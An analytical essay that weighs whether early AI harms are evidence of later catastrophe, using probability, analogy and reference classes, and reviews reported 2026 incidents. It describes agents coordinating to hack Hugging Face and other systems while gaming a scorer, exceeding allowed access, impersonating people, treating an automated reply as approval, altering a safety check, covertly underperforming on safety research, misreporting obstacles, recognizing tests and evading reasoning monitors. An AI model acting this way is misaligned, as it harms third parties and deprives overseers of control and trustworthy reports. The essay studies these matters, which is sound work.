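Even if an early sign is good evidence, people may have stopped listening by the time it arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it, and others rightly dismiss it. When the technology improves, the same alarm is hard to raise again because everyone has learned to regard it as silly.

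Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in science fiction, a machine crosses a bright red line when it says it has feelings. Real AI systems said this early on, after learning to imitate human writing, and hardly anyone concluded that they should have rights. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "a dull reddish-brown line", and they think companies and governments will get used to it as it slowly turns redder.

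AI companies responded by changing what the models say about themselves. Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and OpenAI, in its April 2025 guidelines, told ChatGPT not to make confident claims either way. These instructions make the models' statements almost useless as evidence about whether they are conscious, since a conscious model and an unconscious one would now give much the same answer. The same can happen with harmful behaviour. If developers train a model not to talk about deceiving people, its silence on the subject is no longer much evidence about whether it would deceive them.

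It is reasonable to discount someone who has raised false alarms. A smoke alarm that rings for burnt toast one day in ten deserves less attention than one that rings only for fires. If there is a fire one day in a thousand, and the alarm always rings when there is, then a ring means a fire only about 1% of the time. A 1% chance of fire is still a good reason to check the kitchen, and it doesn't justify removing the battery. The Lemoine effect is harmful when people do the equivalent of removing the battery, and so miss later alarms that have a different cause.

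Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will respond to a possible warning even when doing so requires little sacrifice. Some biologists modify viruses to make them deadlier or more infectious. Yudkowsky and Soares think this work brings little benefit, and few researchers do it. Even a small chance that Covid had leaked from a laboratory was a reason to restrict the work, but it was still largely unrestricted in August 2025.

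They also wrote at the time that humanity had met the warning signs from AI with a collective shrug. The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that people can still be alarmed, although those pauses were short and voluntary.

### Whether anything would count against the danger

Critics often complain that nothing could refute this line of thought. If an AI does harm, it has shown its true nature, and if it behaves well, it is biding its time. Barnett and colleagues illustrate the complaint with an office worker who brings in homemade cookies. Generosity could explain the cookies, and so could a plan to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of murderous intent, nobody should take the second explanation seriously. They think the same applies to the idea that friendly AI systems are secretly planning to kill people.

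The complaint is fair against anyone who says that harm and good behaviour both raise the estimate of danger, since only one of them can. It is also fair against anyone who says that harm raises the estimate but good behaviour leaves it unchanged. If dangerous and harmless systems are equally likely to behave well, they are equally likely to misbehave, so harm wouldn't change the estimate either.

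Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this mistake by saying that good behaviour is very weak evidence rather than none. Suppose that in any given month, 2% of dangerous systems and 0.1% of harmless ones do something that looks like an attempt to escape. One such act raises the estimated probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to 69%, but a month without one lowers it only to 9.8%. An alarming act can be strong evidence even though its absence is very weak evidence. This defence weakens over time, however, because the evidence from months without such an act accumulates. After five years of them, the estimate would fall to about 3.4%, provided that each month is an independent test and the systems don't change.

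Defenders also say that a forecast can be tested only against a rival forecast. Someone who predicts that AI will never plan ahead disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the next few years, so events in those years can show who is right. But an optimist who also expects AI to become very capable and to behave well until it could take control disagrees with them only about what happens after that. Earlier events can't favor either forecast, so the optimist's is just as untested.

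One of the best pieces of evidence that Barnett and colleagues offer is their claim that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. An optimist would expect this improvement, but it also happens in Bostrom's story before the researchers open the sandbox.

Barnett and colleagues have a better point about what kind of theory the early harms support. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism as signs that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the cases fit human drives better. The cases may count against the theory that it's easy to make AI nice, yet still not favour alien drives over human ones. A likelihood ratio compares two particular hypotheses, so the same harm can give a high ratio against one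 rival and a low one against another. Humanlike drives wouldn't be very reassuring, since humans hunted the moa to extinction, though Barnett and colleagues note that most people, like most chatbots, are not violent bigots.

If both sides expect the same early behaviour, seeing it shouldn't change either side's estimate. A colleague's cookies seem harmless because we have long experience of colleagues, who almost never poison anyone. Suppose one colleague in ten million is a poisoner, and poisoners are ten times as likely as other people to bring in cookies. The chance that these cookies are poisoned is still only about one in a million. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent machines, so anyone who is sure that they would kill us, or sure that they wouldn't, needs another basis for that confidence.

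### What an analogy can establish

One possible source for the estimate is the comparison with other species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such an argument: two things are alike in some known respects, the first has a further feature, and so the second probably has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that, like the Earth, other planets orbit the sun, rotate and in some cases have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they might be inhabited.

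Counting similarities doesn't tell us how good an argument by analogy is. For example, being the same colour has the same logical properties as being the same length, but the fact that swans of the same colour often live in groups gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. No one has found a general rule that separates good analogies from bad ones, and Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal formula.

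Philosophers have nevertheless proposed some useful conditions. In 1966 Mary Hesse set three:

- The two things must have observable similarities.
- In the familiar case, causes must connect the known similarities to the further feature.
- Nothing essential to those causes may be known to be missing from the new case.

According to the encyclopedia, these are too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for instance, listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause that linked those similarities to the attraction. Bartha requires only that the familiar case contain a clear connection of some kind between the known similarities and the further feature, and that there be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case.

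The gorilla comparison easily meets Hesse's first condition, since people and AI systems both solve problems, use tools and work in groups. Whether it meets the others depends on what we think caused the harm to gorillas. If people harmed them because they were hungry and had growing families to feed, an essential cause is missing in AI systems, which don't eat or have children. But the same cause could apply to AI if people harmed gorillas because land and timber are useful for almost any purpose. People who disagree about instrumental convergence are therefore also disagreeing about whether the analogy works, even if they don't mention it.

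The case of the moa suggests a different comparison, between how fast hunters killed the birds and how fast the birds could breed. For AI, the corresponding question is whether harms will build up faster than people can repair them. An important difference is that moa couldn't choose to breed faster, whereas people can decide to speed up repairs.

A closer analogy can even make a weaker argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some evidence that life could exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because it's colder now. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was the more promising place. Similarly, someone might point out that early humans depended on others for what they needed, as present AI systems do. This makes the two cases more alike, but it also makes early harm less likely, because dependence gives a newcomer a reason to hold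 back.

People can use an analogy to argue that a conclusion is probable, or only that it deserves investigation. Darwin compared natural selection with the breeding of farm animals and said that this made his idea probable "in some very slight degree". He then tested the idea against many facts. Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity with "Let the experiment be made." The comparison with gorillas is a good reason to study what more capable machines would do, but people can't use it to work out whether the probability of disaster is 1% or 50%.

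### Which past cases to count

Estimating a probability from the past requires a reference class, a set of similar cases to count. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this with the figures that AI researchers now give for the probability of human extinction. Anyone could check Graunt's figure by going back to the records, but there are no records of past superintelligences.

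People therefore have to use cases that are only somewhat similar, and they have many to choose from. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 comparisons for AI, including a tool, a brain, an animal, an alien, a weapon and humanity's child. Even someone who chooses to compare AI with human impact on other mammals can start almost anywhere, since between 1% and 88% of species have died out, depending on the group. The starting point can easily matter more than the harm that someone has just seen:

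| Starting estimate | After a harm with a ratio of 1.5 | After a harm with a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 88% | 92% | 99% |

The extinction figures also describe only one kind of newcomer, so they can't show how often newcomers are dangerous. Biologists have studied many others that people carried to new places. In the 1990s Mark Williamson popularised a rough rule that about one in ten of the introduced species that settle successfully becomes a pest. Later work on vertebrates found a much higher share. Some introduced species did little harm at first. Gardeners planted Brazilian pepper, an ornamental shrub, in Florida in the nineteenth century, and it stayed scarce for decades before it took over large areas. Its early record gave no indication of this, even though no deception was involved.

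Introduced species are a much larger reference class than humans alone, but most are no more intelligent than the species they displace, and none had designers. The records can't show whether a large class of loosely similar cases is better than a single close one. A sensible forecaster would try several reference classes and treat the spread of answers as a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

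Whichever class we choose, the cases people remember may also be a biased sample. The dodo is famous because it went extinct. Few people could name a bird that sailors hunted a little and then left alone, and historians have less reason to write about one. This can seriously distort the likelihood ratio.

In the example of the thousand newcomers that gave an estimate of 14%, 90 dangerous newcomers and 540 harmless ones did a small early harm. Historians investigate how each disaster began, and they find the first harm in all 90 cases. Nobody investigates the harmless newcomers, so records survive for only 90 of their 540 small harms. A reader who trusts the records will conclude that half of the newcomers that do a small harm are dangerous. The missing records alone have raised the ratio from 1.5 to 9 and the estimate from 14% to 50%.

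Selection effects can also hide danger. If a newcomer had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to record it, so humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Researchers can reduce the first of these distortions by choosing their cases before they look at how they turned out. For New Zealand, this means following every bird species that lived there when the first settlers arrived, kiwi as well as moa. For AI, it means recording small harms as they happen, even those that seem trivial, along with how capable each system was and how much it was used.

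## Whether harms caused by AI systems have grown with capability

In 2026, AI companies and outside testers published detailed accounts of harm by AI agents, some including results for several models on the same test. The incidents alone suggest that harm has grown with capability. The test results are more mixed, because some kinds of misbehaviour became more common in newer models while others became much rarer.

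### Break-ins by agents during tests

The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems on 8 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It mistakenly gave some of them unsolvable problems. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed signs of other agents, and set up a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

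The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the answer to any problem in the set, so they had little need to steal answers. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and moved further into the company's systems, hoping to find material that would show how the scorer worked, but found little that helped.

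The agents knew that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and they joined in anyway, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't explain their participation. Wijk and colleagues also found that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, however long it ran. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. These findings give some support to the view that groups of agents can become more capable without any member becoming more intelligent.

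After the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, because a set-up mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files.

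Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists further targets of OpenAI's agents, including two US government websites and a service that distributes Ruby programs. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images supplied by ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites.

The known damage is mostly intrusion and lost privacy. Agents saw files they had no right to see, and Hugging Face reported a sophisticated cyberattack to the FBI. The damage is serious for the organisations involved but far from the catastrophe predicted in the early-harm argument.

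At least one small harm happened in ordinary use. The Indian Express (2026) reports that an Australian user asked an AI assistant built on Claude to book an exclusive gym class. The assistant found flaws in the booking system and reportedly removed another member from the waiting list to move its user up. The user hadn't told it to remove anyone.

### The same test on different models

To find out whether a more capable model behaves worse, researchers have to put several models in the same situation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this by accident in July while comparing seven models over 122 runs of hacking exercises in simulated networks. It had given the agents real internet access to download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

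AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world. The figures in the report imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
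|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one run in 35. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. One agent also took most of the 19 actions in a single long effort. The table is therefore good evidence that such behaviour can happen, but weak evidence of how often each model would misbehave.

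AISI then built a simulation based on this kind of behaviour. It gave models difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer and more capable model, carried out a complete attack on an outside software project without being asked in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* notes that GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests.

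Of the measurements so far, this one best supports the early-harm argument. Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's in the same simulation, so the design of the exercise can't explain the difference by itself. Skill may explain part of it, because the test counted completed attacks. If both models had tried to attack in 40% of runs, with Sol succeeding about one time in six and Astra about three times in four, the results would have been roughly the same as those observed. But AISI also found that Astra took other unauthorized actions more often, such as using fake identities to deceive developers, so it was probably more inclined to attempt attacks too.

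Astra's behaviour also depended heavily on its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes results supplied by AISI. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The change in wording cut the rate about thirtyfold, a much larger effect than the difference between Astra and Sol.

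Clear instructions are an easy way to reduce harm, but they work only if the person writing them thinks of the danger. AISI didn't tell the agents in its July tests to stay off other people's systems, partly because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

A model can also look more careful while doing more harm. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, whereas Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

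AISI thinks the simulation's main weakness is that models may have recognised that it wasn't real. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly believed were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But a model that attacks whatever it believes is fake may also attack real systems by mistake. In some earlier incidents, models from other companies attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that the systems were simulated.

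### Misbehaviour that became rarer

In OpenAI's own tests of the same two models, Astra usually behaved better than Sol. The system card gives these rates:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
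| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules about when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Did something seriously wrong in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI designed most of these tests to tempt or confuse the model, so the rates are far higher than they would be in normal use. For the last row, which is closest to normal use, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, replayed the final step with each model, and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. Behaviour counted as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting stored data without asking.

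Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave and the flags were independent, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a thousand. But Astra was more likely than Sol to look for passwords and other credentials.

In September, OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol, a newer model about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags in 50,319 replayed tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour fell by about a third in GPT-6 Sol and by about half in Astra, which is a much better hacker. This counts against the simplest version of the early-harm argument, in which a system's behaviour gets worse as its abilities grow. Developers can change behaviour and ability separately, at least to some extent.

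OpenAI's results might not hold when a model thinks nobody is watching. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

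In one of Apollo Research's simulations, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo, an outside evaluator, therefore doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

Astra's misbehaviour may also be harder to detect, because OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and Astra has more control over that reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told the models how to write their reasoning, for instance in alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 47% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved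 equally often. However, OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests in which it was told to, so there's no particular reason to believe that the monitor missed this much. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, nevertheless suggests that some of the apparent improvements may be warning signs.

The results of the hacking tests are the hardest to reconcile. From Sol to Astra, attacks on off-limits systems fell from 55.4% to zero in OpenAI's test, while complete attacks on outside projects rose from 6.3% to 29.2% in AISI's. Both tests used hard hacking problems that could be bypassed by forbidden means. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, so Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone, but not everything else. This is a guess, but the two results show that no single test can represent misbehaviour in general.

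### Rates, severity and the number of runs

Total harm can grow even if misbehaviour becomes rarer, because it also depends on how many times people run a model and how bad each harm is. Suppose people run a model 1,000 times and 2% of runs cause harm, for a total of 20 harms. If its successor causes harm in only 1% of runs but people run it 10,000 times, the total rises to 100.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
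|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times as many |
| Share of runs that do harm | 2% | 1% | half |
| Harms | 20 | 100 | 5 times as many |
| Average damage per harm | $1,000 | $3,000 | 3 times as much |
| Total damage | $20,000 | $300,000 | 15 times as much |

The developer could truthfully say that its new model was twice as safe per run, even though the total number of harms had risen sharply. To keep that number at 20, the developer would have had to cut the rate of harm per run to 0.2%.

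The severity of harm depends partly on what a model can do when it misbehaves, and models' capabilities have risen quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI asked three OpenAI models to take over part of a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

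The simulated company had no security staff to respond, some protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. So AISI's result doesn't prove that either Astra model could reliably break into a real company with good defences. But Sol's failure suggests that an Astra model could do more damage than Sol through the same lapse of judgement.

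A typical success also took less money and time with the newer model, falling from $429 and about 43 hours with GPT-6 Astra to $168 and about 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The same budget now pays for about two and a half times as many successful runs. Lower prices are one of the main reasons to expect the number of runs to keep growing, though most people will use the models for ordinary work.

People can reduce the severity of harm by noticing misbehaviour sooner. OpenAI's agents were active at Hugging Face for days, and Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when another OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, the company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Although the models became more capable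 of doing damage between July and September, they had less time to do it.

### Other possible causes of the rise

So many incidents came to light in the summer of 2026 that it's tempting to attribute them all to more capable models. Other things could also have produced the increase:

- **Missing safeguards.** The companies' released products have filters that block many cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched these off for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, as AISI had for its own.
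- **Badly configured tests.** Some of OpenAI's agents had impossible problems, and Anthropic's had an internet connection that nobody intended. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where AISI had given them everything they needed.
- **More agents with wider access.** OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, so even a rare kind of behaviour was likely to appear somewhere.
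- **More reporting.** Anthropic found its three break-ins because it went looking for them after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki by May and used it as a message board, but the public heard about it only around the beginning of September.

These causes are partly linked to capability. People give agents harder problems and more freedom because the agents can handle the problems and use the freedom. AISI had allowed internet access in tests of earlier models and considered the risk acceptable. It says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Access stayed much the same while the models became more capable, and then the serious incidents began, as the early-harm argument would lead us to expect.

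A better test would run old and new models through the same badly configured exercises, the same number of times, with the same people looking for misbehaviour. AISI's September simulation comes close, but nobody can rerun the summer's real incidents with weaker models.

### Warnings or poor engineering

Nate Soares sees the incidents as a warning. In an article carried by DT Next, he says the Hugging Face agents committed crimes for which a human would face severe punishment, and calls the attack "GPT's first felony". He thinks developers don't yet know how to make AI care about people. He regards this as an engineering problem they can eventually solve, but fears the race to superintelligence won't leave them enough time.

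Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, compares such incidents to the intelligence warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He is most concerned about how the agents organised themselves, pressured one another to take risks, and passed control to more capable agents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This was her own opinion, and her fellow investigators may not share it.

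Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that the agents then applied what they had learned to impossible problems, with almost unlimited computing budgets and in a poorly secured environment. The writers have spent years arguing against environmental predictions of catastrophe, and they admit that they have no special knowledge of AI. They compare the incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until something fails so that passengers never experience the failure.

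Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise objects to describing agents as if they were people who had turned against their employers. Its writer, Glyn Moody, still takes the incidents seriously and finds it worrying that the agents on the German wiki impersonated a human administrator. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's July incident "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no cyber filters.

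Willison is probably right, but his remark isn't very comforting. If anyone familiar with these models would expect them to attack real targets without filters and network restrictions, then people are relying on those safeguards to work every time.

Volition matters less than the two sides suggest, because the early-harm argument depends on how agents tend to behave, not on any inner will. The Breakthrough Journal essay itself describes a tendency to cheat and explains where it came from. Agents that learned to cheat because they were rewarded for it, and that also do so in new situations, will probably cheat again until someone changes the training.

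The essay's stronger point, about how far to generalise, is that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards, and that every well-known incident involved a test. The gym booking is a small exception, and OpenAI's replayed coding tasks suggest that released models occasionally overstep their authority. In one task, Astra changed a safety check that was blocking a release and then tried to go ahead with the release. An overeager junior employee might do such things, and they don't suggest a plan to seize control. OpenAI's monitor has a higher severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model reached it in the replayed tasks.

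### What later models can tell us

If poor engineering caused the incidents, misbehaviour should keep falling in new models, even much more capable ones, as companies fix their tests, state limits clearly and stop rewarding cheating. If the incidents are warnings of a deeper problem, companies should still be able to remove the faults they know about, but others should appear, some of them harder to detect.

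The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, went beyond its authority more often and was less honest in internal tests about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to trade this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Usefulness and harm could plausibly grow together in this way, because an agent that keeps trying to complete a task will also try more methods that its user would have forbidden.

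In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading some monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

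From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, the rates in OpenAI's tests fell, rose and returned to roughly their earlier low level, while capability grew overall. The initial fall supports the engineering reading, though a steady improvement would have supported it more. Better evasion and greater awareness of tests fit more closely with the view that the incidents are warnings.

OpenAI has also found a fault in GPT-6 Astra that earlier tests had missed. Its researchers noticed that when Astra did AI safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities research. According to results Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the capabilities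 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such difference.

Before Astra's release, AISI looked for sabotage of safety research in its own simulation and found none. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and the monitors did not flag them.

Soares sees this as a sign that developers don't know what is happening inside their models. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says the team has no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. He thinks Astra may be treating the tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them. When the researchers told it to be careful, the gap between the two kinds of task grew by half, which fits his explanation. If he's right, the fault may come from the same caution that made other misbehaviour rarer. Whatever its cause, it could slow safety research more than other work.

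Some future results would be much harder for one side to explain. Poor testing would no longer be a good explanation if a released model broke into somebody's systems and resisted attempts to stop it, despite having its safeguards on, a solvable task and clear limits. The closest case in these accounts is the gym booking, in which one person lost a place on a waiting list. But if several generations of more capable models misbehaved less and less in situations they didn't recognise as tests, the incidents of 2026 would look more like the early faults of a new technology.
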